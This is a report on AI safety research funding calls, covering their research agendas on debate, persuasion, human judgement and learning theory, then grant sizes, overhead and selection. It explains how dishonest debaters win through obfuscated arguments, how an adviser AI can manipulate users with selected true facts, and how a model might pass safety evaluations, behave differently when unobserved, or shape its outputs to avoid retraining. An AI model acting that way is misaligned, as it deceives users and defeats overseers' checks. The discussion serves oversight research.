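A single prover can convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE, but this result requires a full mathematical description of the computation. Debate adds a second prover to handle tasks that lack such a description because they depend on human judgement. Nobody has a formula for whether a contract is well drafted, for example, so theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debate theorem still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, while the single-prover theorem does not, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*.

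#### Obfuscated arguments

OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, revealed a serious flaw in debate. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent cannot find the error, despite knowing there is one.

Suppose two AIs debate whether a very large number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. Both AIs can run a fast test showing that it is not prime. The dishonest AI claims that it is prime anyway, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. To win, the honest AI must choose an interval that does contain one, which requires factoring the number. The security of RSA encryption depends on this being hard. The honest AI therefore loses the debate even though it can easily tell that the number is not prime.

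In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem with "doubly-efficient" debate, in which both debaters have limited computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one AI reports a computation step by step, the other challenges a step, and the judge settles only that dispute. The disadvantage is that the first AI must write out its whole argument in a form a person could judge, instead of expanding only the disputed parts.

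#### Betting on the location of an error

In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, one AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low and says which, and the process repeats on that subclaim. The further off the estimate is, the larger the prover's reward, but only if the prover named the right direction. At the last step, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

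Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator does not have to find the false claim.

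This also makes things harder for honest provers, because the estimator can express doubt about true claims too. An honest argument must therefore be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is unstable, because a 1 per cent doubt about each could, in the worst case, make it certain that at least one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the claim.

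If the AI can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, the prover answers correctly at least 1 − 5ε of the time at equilibrium, where ε is a chosen error tolerance. If the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but the estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from benefiting.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. With five levels of subclaims, an ε of 0.01 and the drug example's stability parameter of 4, the players must come within about two millionths of a point of their best possible payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The exponential factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

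In its call, UK AISI asked complexity theorists whether the protocol used the right notion of stability and whether the exponential cost was necessary. The original definition of stability turned out to be faulty. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported an error in their earlier main theorem, which Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin had found and fixed. The corrected definition uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead of conditional probabilities. It matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity theorists already knew, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses to analyse another protocol.

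#### Fewer questions for the judge, or only one AI

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can decide a debate between two AIs after reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. For example, in a computation with about a million steps, each of which combines two earlier bits, one AI writes down the result of every step and the other names a step it says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, which takes 20 bits, then its result and two inputs, which take 3 more. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the result concerns only the judge's effort.

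Chen, Kalai and Xi returned to a single prover because they doubted that developers could rely on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. No single-prover protocol can work for every computation that uses an oracle. If the outcome depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its outcome stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The verifier can then check only a sample. If errors in 1 per cent of 100,000 judgements would not change the outcome, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 checks, though the constant factors may be large. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) continues this work on robust computations.

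*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the 2018 theorem describes debaters that nobody is likely to build, because even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. The paper concludes that the theory of oversight should focus on what AIs can learn. Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection, because it covers only questions the AI can answer and measures the estimator's effort relative to the prover's. But it still assumes that training leads the debaters to an equilibrium, and whether training does this is also a question about learning.

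### Economics: advice from an interested party

Economists often study situations where one person knows more than another and wants something different. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion, which UK AISI recommends to applicants, is a standard example. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, tells the judge the method, and must report the result truthfully.

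The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
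|---|---|---|---|
| Report favours conviction | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Report favours acquittal | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After an incriminating report, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor therefore wins with probability 0.6, although only 0.3 of defendants are guilty and the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor has done. The prosecutor can't do better, because the judge's beliefs must average 0.3 across all reports, so reports that raise the belief to 0.5 can occur at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since following the reports leads to 30 wrong verdicts in 100, the same number as acquitting everyone.

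Suppose an AI adviser earns its developer a commission on a financial product that suits 30 per cent of users, and users buy if they think the product is at least 50 per cent likely to suit them. If the adviser recommends it to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the rest, 60 per cent of users will buy, because the product suits half of those it is recommended to. A developer cannot solve this problem just by training the AI never to state a falsehood, because the adviser can choose which true facts to present.

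In this model, users could defend themselves by insisting on 90 per cent confidence that a product suits them before buying. The adviser could then persuade at most a third of them (0.3/0.9), and nine in ten buyers would get a suitable product. But users would have to stick to that rule even when a product was 60 per cent likely to suit them and buying seemed the better choice. UK AISI asks economists for mechanisms of this sort that would make an AI share more information, such as limits on the form of its messages.

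Other parts of the example apply less well to AI. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that the judge understands, whereas users seldom know how an AI decides what to tell them. Without that commitment, a judge who knew that the prosecutor always wanted a conviction would ignore the recommendations. A trained model does resemble a committed sender in that its parameters stay the same over many conversations, so an outsider could sample its advice and estimate the rule it follows.

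The prosecutor's aims are also fixed, but a developer can change an AI's aims by retraining it. UK AISI asks how retraining affects the theory, since an AI that knows it is in training might choose its messages to avoid being changed. Finally, the judge draws correct conclusions from the evidence, while many users trust a fluent answer more than they should, so an adviser could persuade them more than 60 per cent of the time.

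Contract theory has a similar gap. In a 2015 paper, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer does not know what actions a worker could take, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of output. The result assumes that the worker cannot cause severe harm, for example through sabotage. UK AISI does not want to make that assumption about AI, so it asks economists to find the best contract when such harm is possible, weighing the chance of harm against the usefulness of the system.

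Critics may object that economic models need rational agents with stable preferences, and that language models may be neither rational nor stable. UK AISI accepts that the standard model may be wrong and invites alternatives. It asks whether behavioural economics would predict different behaviour from powerful AIs, and how sensitive the persuasion model is to errors and limited rationality. Schmidt Sciences defines a goal by behaviour, as whatever the system reliably steers towards across contexts, and asks when "goal" is the wrong description. Under that definition, an economist can measure a model's behaviour first and use a theory of incentives only if the behaviour is consistent enough. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two leading theorists of information design, have taken up the subject in a project UK AISI funded.

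### Cognitive science: errors that human judges share

The theorems about debate assume that human judgement is always or nearly always right. UK AISI asks cognitive scientists what happens when it is wrong. In its formulation, an AI with more knowledge than its human raters produces answers, the raters say which they prefer, and developers train the AI on those preferences. The raters have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and the problem is to design a process that still rewards good answers.

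Adding raters can make a majority vote more or less accurate, depending on whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two answers is correct. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a confident tone misleads people on some questions, so that each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right on about 2 per cent of those questions.

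Shared human biases also limit the single-prover protocols. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a computation more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which works for random errors but not for a bias most people share. UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, and it asks complexity theorists whether an estimator could block questions that exploit them.

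The institute suggests testing several remedies. One is to give more weight to confident raters, which should help if people know when they are guessing but could make matters worse if a bias makes them confidently wrong. Raters could also discuss an answer before voting. They could be given more time, although research on decision-making suggests that people should decide quickly on very hard questions as well as very easy ones. Raters could also use a weaker AI as an assistant, and researchers would measure whether they ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

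UK AISI also wants researchers to test the debate protocols with people in both roles. In OpenAI's early experiments, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language as well as obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but a later experiment with people did not use it. Cross-examination is hard to reproduce with people because the questioner needs to consult a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which point would matter, and people can't be copied the way software can.

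The errors may also change once training begins. A laboratory study measures how people respond to a given set of answers, but training changes the answers to suit the people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in AI systems that do alignment research, training removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so those that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. An online version of the paper adds that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a source.

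UK AISI anticipated part of this problem in its call, where it lists the independence of evidence as a research topic and asks for experiments on whether small changes in the inputs to an oversight protocol alter its results. Such experiments would be most informative if researchers trained the AI against the same judges they were studying, because they cannot tell from a list of known human biases which ones the AI would learn to exploit.

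### Learning theory: many solutions fit the same data

Training data determine what a model should do on the training examples but not on other inputs. Suppose a model is trained on three points, where inputs of 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 1 and 2. The rule "output equals input" fits them. So does the formula x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the extra term is zero at all three points. When the input is 3, the formula gives 3 + 6c, which could be any number, and more tests at the original three points would not reveal c.

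A learner with an inductive bias towards simple formulas will choose c = 0. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that a neural network's inductive biases come from its design, its training algorithm, the order of its training data and how developers split text into pieces. Theorists cannot yet describe these biases well enough to predict what a large network will learn.

Schmidt Sciences illustrates how an underspecified objective can lead to harm with the example of a model that learns to pass safety evaluations instead of learning to be safe. If the evaluators catch every unsafe action during training, this model gets the same reward as a safe one, and the two behave differently only when the evaluators are absent or mistaken. Schmidt therefore asks why models settle on one solution among many and which theoretical predictions about this hold for real networks.

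Classical learning theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data if it has enough training examples for its flexibility. Modern networks are so flexible that these worst-case guarantees are weak, yet the networks often do well on new data. Open Philanthropy was interested in research that would explain why. It warned that any explanation must deal with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A theory of why networks succeed must therefore account for the features of real-world data that suit them.

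UK AISI also asks when during training a network settles on one solution over another. Two training runs of the same design can end differently, with one network memorising examples and the other learning a general rule. Some evidence suggests that early training can permanently set a network's biases, much as the brain has critical periods for developing certain abilities. If researchers could measure a few quantities that predict the outcome, developers could intervene during training instead of testing the finished model.

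Even a successful theory might provide too weak a guarantee. Results in this area, including the one for prover-estimator debate, typically guarantee good behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce 10,000 errors in 100 million uses, and in some settings a single error could be a disaster. UK AISI asks whether theorists can keep the error rate that low after release and limit the damage from the remaining errors.

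The standard theorems also assume that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption fails when people use a model in new ways. Open Philanthropy suggested assuming that inputs change only in certain realistic ways, which might allow useful predictions where a fully general theory allows none. Developers can also keep training on new inputs as they arrive, but UK AISI points out that this limits only the average error. In its alignment team's research agenda, UK AISI describes mathematical guarantees as one part of the case that a system is safe, alongside tests of its behaviour and studies of its internals, and relies on experiments to show whether the theory applies to real models.

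## Award size, overhead, duration and research support

An economist who finds a suitable question in a call still needs a grant that pays for what they lack, usually time and someone who can run experiments on language models, and that lasts long enough to hire that person. The university also has to accept the funder's limit on overhead, which can leave the economist's department paying part of the overhead itself.

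### Award sizes and lengths

The table below includes one government programme, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with money from Open Philanthropy and announced in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

| Call | Award and length |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $100,000 to $500,000 for projects, $500,000 to $1.5M for research centres; projects up to three years |
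| NSF, 2023 and 2024 | Up to $800,000 for up to three years, or up to $1.5M for up to four |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | Typically $50,000 to $5M; single projects usually six months to two years |
| Schmidt Sciences, March 2025 | Up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months |
| Alignment Project, July 2025 | £50,000 to £1M |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1M, or $1M to $5M and above; one to three years |

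Many of the 2015 awards were near the bottom of their range. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. This surprised Open Philanthropy's staff, who would have expected a single graduate student to cost more. With the maximum overhead of 15 per cent, $51,000 a year would have been left for research. Open Philanthropy planned to find out why the projects cost so little. Part of the reason is probably that the Future of Life Institute encouraged "tight budgeting" and reduced the average grant to fund more projects, which worried some applicants.

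How much researchers can do with $60,000 depends on their field. The institute let grantees spend the money on summer salaries, teaching buyouts, or writing a book. This was enough for a legal scholar or an economic theorist who mainly needed time to do a good deal, but not for a psychologist who needed a full-time programmer.

Schmidt's 2025 maximum of $500,000 over 18 months comes to about $333,000 a year, more than five times the 2015 average before adjusting for inflation. The short duration is difficult for newcomers. A doctorate usually takes four years or more, so the grant cannot fund a new student to completion. If recruiting a postdoctoral researcher takes six months, a third of the grant period has passed before the work begins. Schmidt's 2026 call allows up to three years, though the funder does not guarantee extra time for projects that run late.

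Open Philanthropy's range was wide because it offered several kinds of grant. Applicants could ask for research expenses alone, including payments to companies that collect data from people. An expenses-only grant would suit a psychologist whose university already pays their salary. Applicants could also ask for a start-up package for a new academic laboratory. Graduate students were eligible too, for example if they needed more computing power for an ambitious experiment.

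### What a cap on overhead costs a university

American universities negotiate a rate for indirect costs, or overhead, with the federal government. MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* gives a rate of 62 per cent for most on-campus research in the 2026 financial year, so MIT counts 62 cents of overhead for every dollar of eligible direct costs, which are the costs of the project itself. Tuition, equipment, rent and most of the money passed to partner institutions are not eligible.

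Because Schmidt's 10 per cent cap applies to the whole award, a $1 million award provides $900,000 for the project and at most $100,000 for overhead. If MIT's 62 per cent overhead rate applies to all the direct costs, overhead is 0.62 × $900,000 = $558,000, a shortfall of $458,000. If the project spends $200,000 on equipment and tuition, which the rate excludes, overhead falls to 0.62 × $700,000 = $434,000 and the shortfall to $334,000.

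Open Philanthropy's cap is slightly stricter because it is 10 per cent of direct costs, not of the total. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows $10 of overhead in a $110 grant, for example, but not in a $100 grant. The Future of Life Institute did not specify what its 15 per cent was a share of. The next table assumes that it meant the whole award and that all direct costs are eligible, and applies MIT's current rate to $1 million under each set of terms.

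| Terms | Available for the project | Overhead the funder pays | Overhead at 62% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special cap (NSF) | $617,000 | $383,000 | $383,000 | None |
| 15% of the award (2015 call) | $850,000 | $150,000 | $527,000 | $377,000 |
| 10% of the award (Schmidt) | $900,000 | $100,000 | $558,000 | $458,000 |
| 10% of direct costs (Open Philanthropy) | $909,000 | $91,000 | $564,000 | $473,000 |

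The cap leaves the project $283,000 more to spend under Schmidt's terms than under NSF's, but someone has to cover the difference. MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* explains that the university never waives overhead on sponsored research, because it regards the rate as a measure of real, audited costs. It fills the gap from central and local funds, which researchers must request before they submit a proposal. Their department head reviews the request, and a head of economics might reasonably ask why the department should subsidise what looks like a computer science project.

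Other universities ask for much less. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences generally expects foundations to pay overhead equal to 15 per cent of direct costs (*FAS Indirect Cost (IDC) Shortfall Recovery Process*). By that standard, Schmidt's $1 million award falls short by only $35,000, and an award at the 2015 cap does not fall short at all. Harvard professors can cover a shortfall by charging part of their normal salary to the grant or by using discretionary research money. As a last resort, they can ask for a waiver, which needs the dean's approval only above $50,000. Early-career awards for junior faculty are generally exempt.

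Some universities may refuse awards with reduced overhead. *Facilities and Administrative Cost Waivers*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, warns that the university's vice president for research might recommend refusing such an award. Western Carolina University (2005) accepts a lower rate if the sponsor imposes it on all awardees and the researcher can show this in writing. Funders help applicants by stating the cap in the call, which meets both conditions.

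Funders have offered ways around limits on overhead. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited applicants whose universities objected to its overhead cap to ask about other organisations that could administer the grant. In 2025, Open Philanthropy was willing to consider paying through a university's gift office, since some universities charge no overhead on donations. Applicants need to know about these options early. Open Philanthropy's advisers found that some applicants in 2015 were confused about the overhead rules.

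Overhead rules also affect who should lead a joint project. Coefficient Giving does not let the main grantee charge overhead on money it passes to partners. If an economist leads a project and sends half the budget to a machine learning laboratory elsewhere, the economist's university manages the whole grant but collects overhead only on its own half. Schmidt also prefers to pay the lead university and have it manage the partners. It may be easier for an outside researcher's university if the laboratory leads.

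### Paying for one year at a time

Most of the projects funded in 2015 were planned for several years but were funded through a series of one-year grants because of how the Future of Life Institute's own funding was structured. Some grantees gave feedback on this to Open Philanthropy, whose programme officer Daniel Dewey had helped administer the awards. Open Philanthropy concluded that true multi-year grants would have made it easier for grantees to plan work, hire people and get university approval. It called this a minor lesson that did not noticeably change its view of the programme. The problem may be larger for newcomers. An established laboratory can often keep a student on with money from another grant, whereas an economist with a single AI safety grant probably has no other way to pay a programmer.

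Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* describes funding for large projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants. Later payments "are not assured" and depend on the team's progress towards its own goals, as described in its annual report. Schmidt Sciences prefers gifts because they need only a simple letter, while grants need a signed agreement covering matters such as intellectual property and liability. It also wants to be able to change the terms quickly when local conditions change.

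Saving paperwork is a good reason to make gifts, but not to limit them to a year, since a simple letter could promise three years of money. Annual payments let the funder stop supporting a project that is going badly. That may make a funder more willing to support someone with no record in the field, but it shifts the risk to the people the project hires.

Schmidt's answers to applicants only partly address this problem. When asked whether annual gifts limited teams to one-year contracts for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, Schmidt replied that it can pay several years in advance for particular posts if a university requires this before hiring, as some do under French law. Other universities have to decide whether to offer longer contracts without being sure they will receive the money. The Alignment Project instead pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to spend its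 own money first.

### Computing, engineers and advice

Researchers without a machine learning laboratory may need help that a larger grant would not easily buy. Schmidt Sciences' 2025 call offered computing through the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and OpenAI credits, which pay for queries to the company's models. In 2026 it offered its own computing resources or money to buy computing elsewhere, credits with several leading AI companies, and help from software engineers at its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. The UK AI Security Institute offered Alignment Project grantees cloud computing and credits, and an alignment researcher "to bounce ideas off throughout the project". Private funders in the project's coalition could also invest in commercial alignment work.

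Researchers from different fields need different parts of this support. A psychologist who tests how a chatbot responds to pressure can do much of the work with credits, because the experiment needs only the model's answers. A statistician who wants to estimate rare failures from a network's internal activity needs a model whose parameters are available, because credits for a company's model normally give no access to its internals. The statistician also needs computers to run the model and probably an engineer to write the code.

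A complexity theorist may need no computing at all. The greater danger is spending a year on a theorem whose assumptions no real AI system satisfies, a problem an alignment researcher could point out in the first month. The adviser might also steer the theorist towards problems the adviser already favours, though the theorist can ignore the advice. The institute's offer is the most useful of these for people new to safety, because they need help judging which results would matter, and money and computers don't provide it.

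Schmidt also supports its grantees through annual meetings, where it introduces them to one another, to other funders and to safety researchers at the leading AI companies. It advises grantees outside the United States to pay for trips to the US from other sources in most cases, because American tax rules may apply to grant money spent there.

### The route through the National Science Foundation

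A philanthropy can pay a public agency to run an academic programme instead of setting up its own. Open Philanthropy had seen signs that this could work. In its 2017 review, it noted that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued that an NSF call should include language similar to the Future of Life Institute's. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government calls than it had thought.

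In 2023, NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF planned to spend $20 million in two annual rounds of $10 million, with about nine awards in each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Each dollar of that grant therefore led to four dollars of research funding, provided that NSF would not otherwise have spent the rest on similar research.

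For a university, NSF's terms were easier than a philanthropy's. NSF set no special limit on indirect costs and prohibited applicants from volunteering to share project costs. It planned to make standard grants, in which it commits the full amount at the start. But only universities and nonprofit research organisations in the United States could apply, and full overhead leaves less money for the project itself. At MIT's current rate, an $800,000 award over three years provides about $165,000 a year for direct costs, compared with $240,000 under Schmidt's cap.

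Open Philanthropy also gave up control over selection. An NSF programme officer reviewed each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts, and NSF made the final decisions. The philanthropies could observe the process and read anonymised reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. NSF sends applicants the full text of their reviews, which helps newcomers whose first proposal is rejected. But applicants had to start with a full proposal, including a project description of up to 15 pages.

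The call suited engineers best. Applicants had to define safety precisely for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would check it. The larger awards required experiments on an actual system. Control engineers already work this way. An economist could in principle have met the requirements, but little in the call resembled economics.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more money and projects than planned. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley proposed to study power systems under rare and unexpected events. A University of Virginia team proposed to search for realistic situations that make self-driving cars fail. Only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. One was a Harvard project on mathematical guarantees that generative systems will behave as intended.

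The second round included more work on language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois. They planned to measure inconsistency and invented facts in a model's answers using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Both are computer scientists, and they intended to ask NSF for further support when the grant ended.

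NSF's programme reached beyond machine learning. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of its investigators came from control theory, formal methods, or the study of physical machines run by software. NSF therefore funded a kind of expertise that Schmidt had turned away in its 2024 agenda, which excluded conventional formal verification. The workshop's organisers still thought the group too narrow, so they invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing.

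Government grants promised for several years can still be cut off early. In 2025 NSF terminated many existing grants, and the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* describes a letter in which Democrats in Congress asked for an appeals process. The government also suspended NSF grants at UCLA, which shared one of the programme's first awards, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them that August, according to UCLA's *2025 Federal Administration Transition* (2025).

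## Who applied and how proposals were selected

About one application in eight led to a grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, and about one in thirteen did in the first round of the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences have explained how they choose proposals, but they do not give the number of applications on their pages for the technical calls. The published figures are not broken down by applicants' discipline, so it is unclear whether economists and psychologists did better or worse than machine learning researchers.

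### From first application to award

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call drew about 300 applications asking for about $100 million in total (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). The response surprised Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, given the short notice and unusual topic. Expert reviewers picked "roughly the strongest quarter", or about 75, and the institute invited those applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. A review panel met in late June and chose the 37 winners.

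The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and "actionability", meaning whether other people could use the results. It shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

| Stage | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Alignment Project, first round |
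|---|---|---|
| First applications | About 300 | More than 800 |
| Invited to submit a full proposal | About 75 (25% of applications) | 101 (just under 13% of applications) |
| Funded | 37 (about 49% of those invited) | 60 (59% of those invited) |
| Overall success rate | About 12% | Just under 7.5% |

The Alignment Project was about twice as selective at the first stage and slightly less selective at the last. About 700 of its roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants had written only an expression of interest (EOI), which spared them the work of a full proposal. However, this meant that most decisions were based on the shortest document, where an economist has the least room to explain an unfamiliar idea.

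The 2015 call looks more competitive when measured by money than by the number of proposals funded. The winners shared about $7 million, or 7 per cent of what all applicants had asked for. The average request was about $330,000 and the average award was about $190,000, partly because the institute, on the advice of its first-round reviewers, told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

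That advice probably changed who stayed in the competition. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes conversations with several finalists who were considering withdrawing because the proposal was long and the grant was small. Those finalists stayed, but some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why the winning projects included relatively little deep learning. Because of the withdrawals, the panel judged fewer full proposals than the institute had invited, so the true success rate at that stage was higher than 49 per cent.

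Success rates are a poor guide to how welcoming a call is. A funder that persuades hundreds of hesitant newcomers to apply will have a low success rate even if its reviewers treat them fairly. Some funders also let one researcher submit several applications, so the number of applications can exceed the number of applicants.

### Money that arrived during selection

Both funders raised more money after opening their calls, which let them fund more projects. In 2015, Elon Musk's donation provided at most $6 million for the awards. Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications, concluded that good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. When it made that decision, about eight of the 37 projects that eventually won were below the cut-off. Without them, the overall success rate would have been about 10 per cent instead of 12. Open Philanthropy later noted that the institute might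 have funded some of the eight anyway by giving other projects less.

The terms of Musk's donation also affected which proposals could win. The institute had to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project costing $300,000 would have taken all of its funding from the first year's money, while the same project spread over three years would have taken $100,000 from each year. The institute therefore could not spend its whole budget if it funded many short projects. An applicant who didn't know this could have lost funding by proposing a short project. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped rearrange about ten budgets to fit the rule.

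The Alignment Project's funding grew from about £15 million at its launch to £27 million when it announced the awards. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first round used all £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. At that average, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist, though the institute could have funded more projects with smaller grants.

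### Calls without application figures

The most regrettable gap is the number of applications to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. This number would be the most basic result of the funder's experiment to gauge demand, but neither the call page nor later posts by the funder's staff give it.

Open Philanthropy assessed expressions of interest as they arrived. It asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. For a small grant, this and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision. Larger grants needed more discussion, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

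The team's total spending is only a rough measure of demand, since it covers all the team's grants, not only those from the call. Mendel (2025) reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for a fellowship with the team, puts the 2025 figure above $150 million. The team also tripled in size over the year, so the growth in spending may reflect its capacity to review proposals as much as the number of good ones.

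Schmidt Sciences names funded projects but does not give the number of applications. Its programme page features 27 projects on understanding safety, the same number as in the first set of awards, and 20 on inference-time compute. Those 20 awards would mean a success rate of 10 per cent if 200 teams had applied to the inference-time call, or 2.5 per cent if 800 had. The difference would matter to an economist deciding whether to spend a month on a proposal.

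The same page lists no awards from Schmidt's 2026 call, for which Schmidt had promised summer decisions. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that Schmidt had not published the total for that call either. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners expected to make decisions on their joint call in autumn 2026, and their call page gives no application figures. The Alignment Project has no second-round figures to compare with those from the first, since UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

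### How reviewers affect the result

The best evidence that individual reviewers matter comes from 2015. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage, and 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the 10 would have advanced without him. Four won grants, the panel rejected four, and Open Philanthropy's notes do not show whether the other two were rejected or withdrawn.

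If Open Philanthropy is right, proposals that one reviewer, Amodei, spoke up for took about 13 per cent of the places in the second round and 11 per cent of the final awards. Four of his ten proposals won grants, compared with about half of the rest, but with so few proposals that difference could easily be chance. Without him, the first-round reviewers would therefore have dropped several proposals that the panel later judged worth funding. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei may have spoken up for the same proposals again in the second round.

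Reviewers also disagreed about the overall quality of the proposals. The Future of Life Institute polled its reviewers to estimate how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. They still thought the final decisions were good, and saw no undue preference for either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. However, Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge, because it was a contributor and had an adviser on the panel.

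Some applicants worried about who was on the panel. Open Philanthropy disclosed many ties between its staff and applicants. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Five had been employees or associates of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Daniel Dewey, who helped run the call, was a research fellow. Such ties were hard to avoid in such a small field, and there is no evidence that they changed a decision. But a labour economist applying for the first time would have had no such connections and would have depended on a stranger to see the point of the proposal.

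#### Decisions by a funder's own staff

At Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, staff investigate proposals and often help redesign them. Mendel, one of these investigators, recalled that the researcher Jason Gross once asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million for a much larger project in software verification. They later founded a company, and told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

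This way of working can help newcomers, who may not know how much they could ask for. It also makes the results depend closely on what the staff understand. Mendel wrote that when the team neglects a topic, it is probably because the team lacks the time to think about it or the expertise "to tell good proposals from bad". A fellow grantmaker, who said they knew interpretability and theory much less well than Mendel, commented that the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in those areas without Mendel.

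The same reasoning applies to economics. If no investigator can judge a proposal on mechanism design, the team may reject a good one, or never receive it because nobody thought to encourage it. A shortage of staff makes this worse, since proposals from an unfamiliar discipline take longer to check. The team had three grant investigators in late 2025, or one for every $47 million it gave that year. In a comment on Mendel's post, a critic of the funder suggested a partial remedy: letting experienced researchers recommend grants without leaving their own work. The critic meant alignment specialists, but a funder could do the same with economists.

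#### Panels and coalitions

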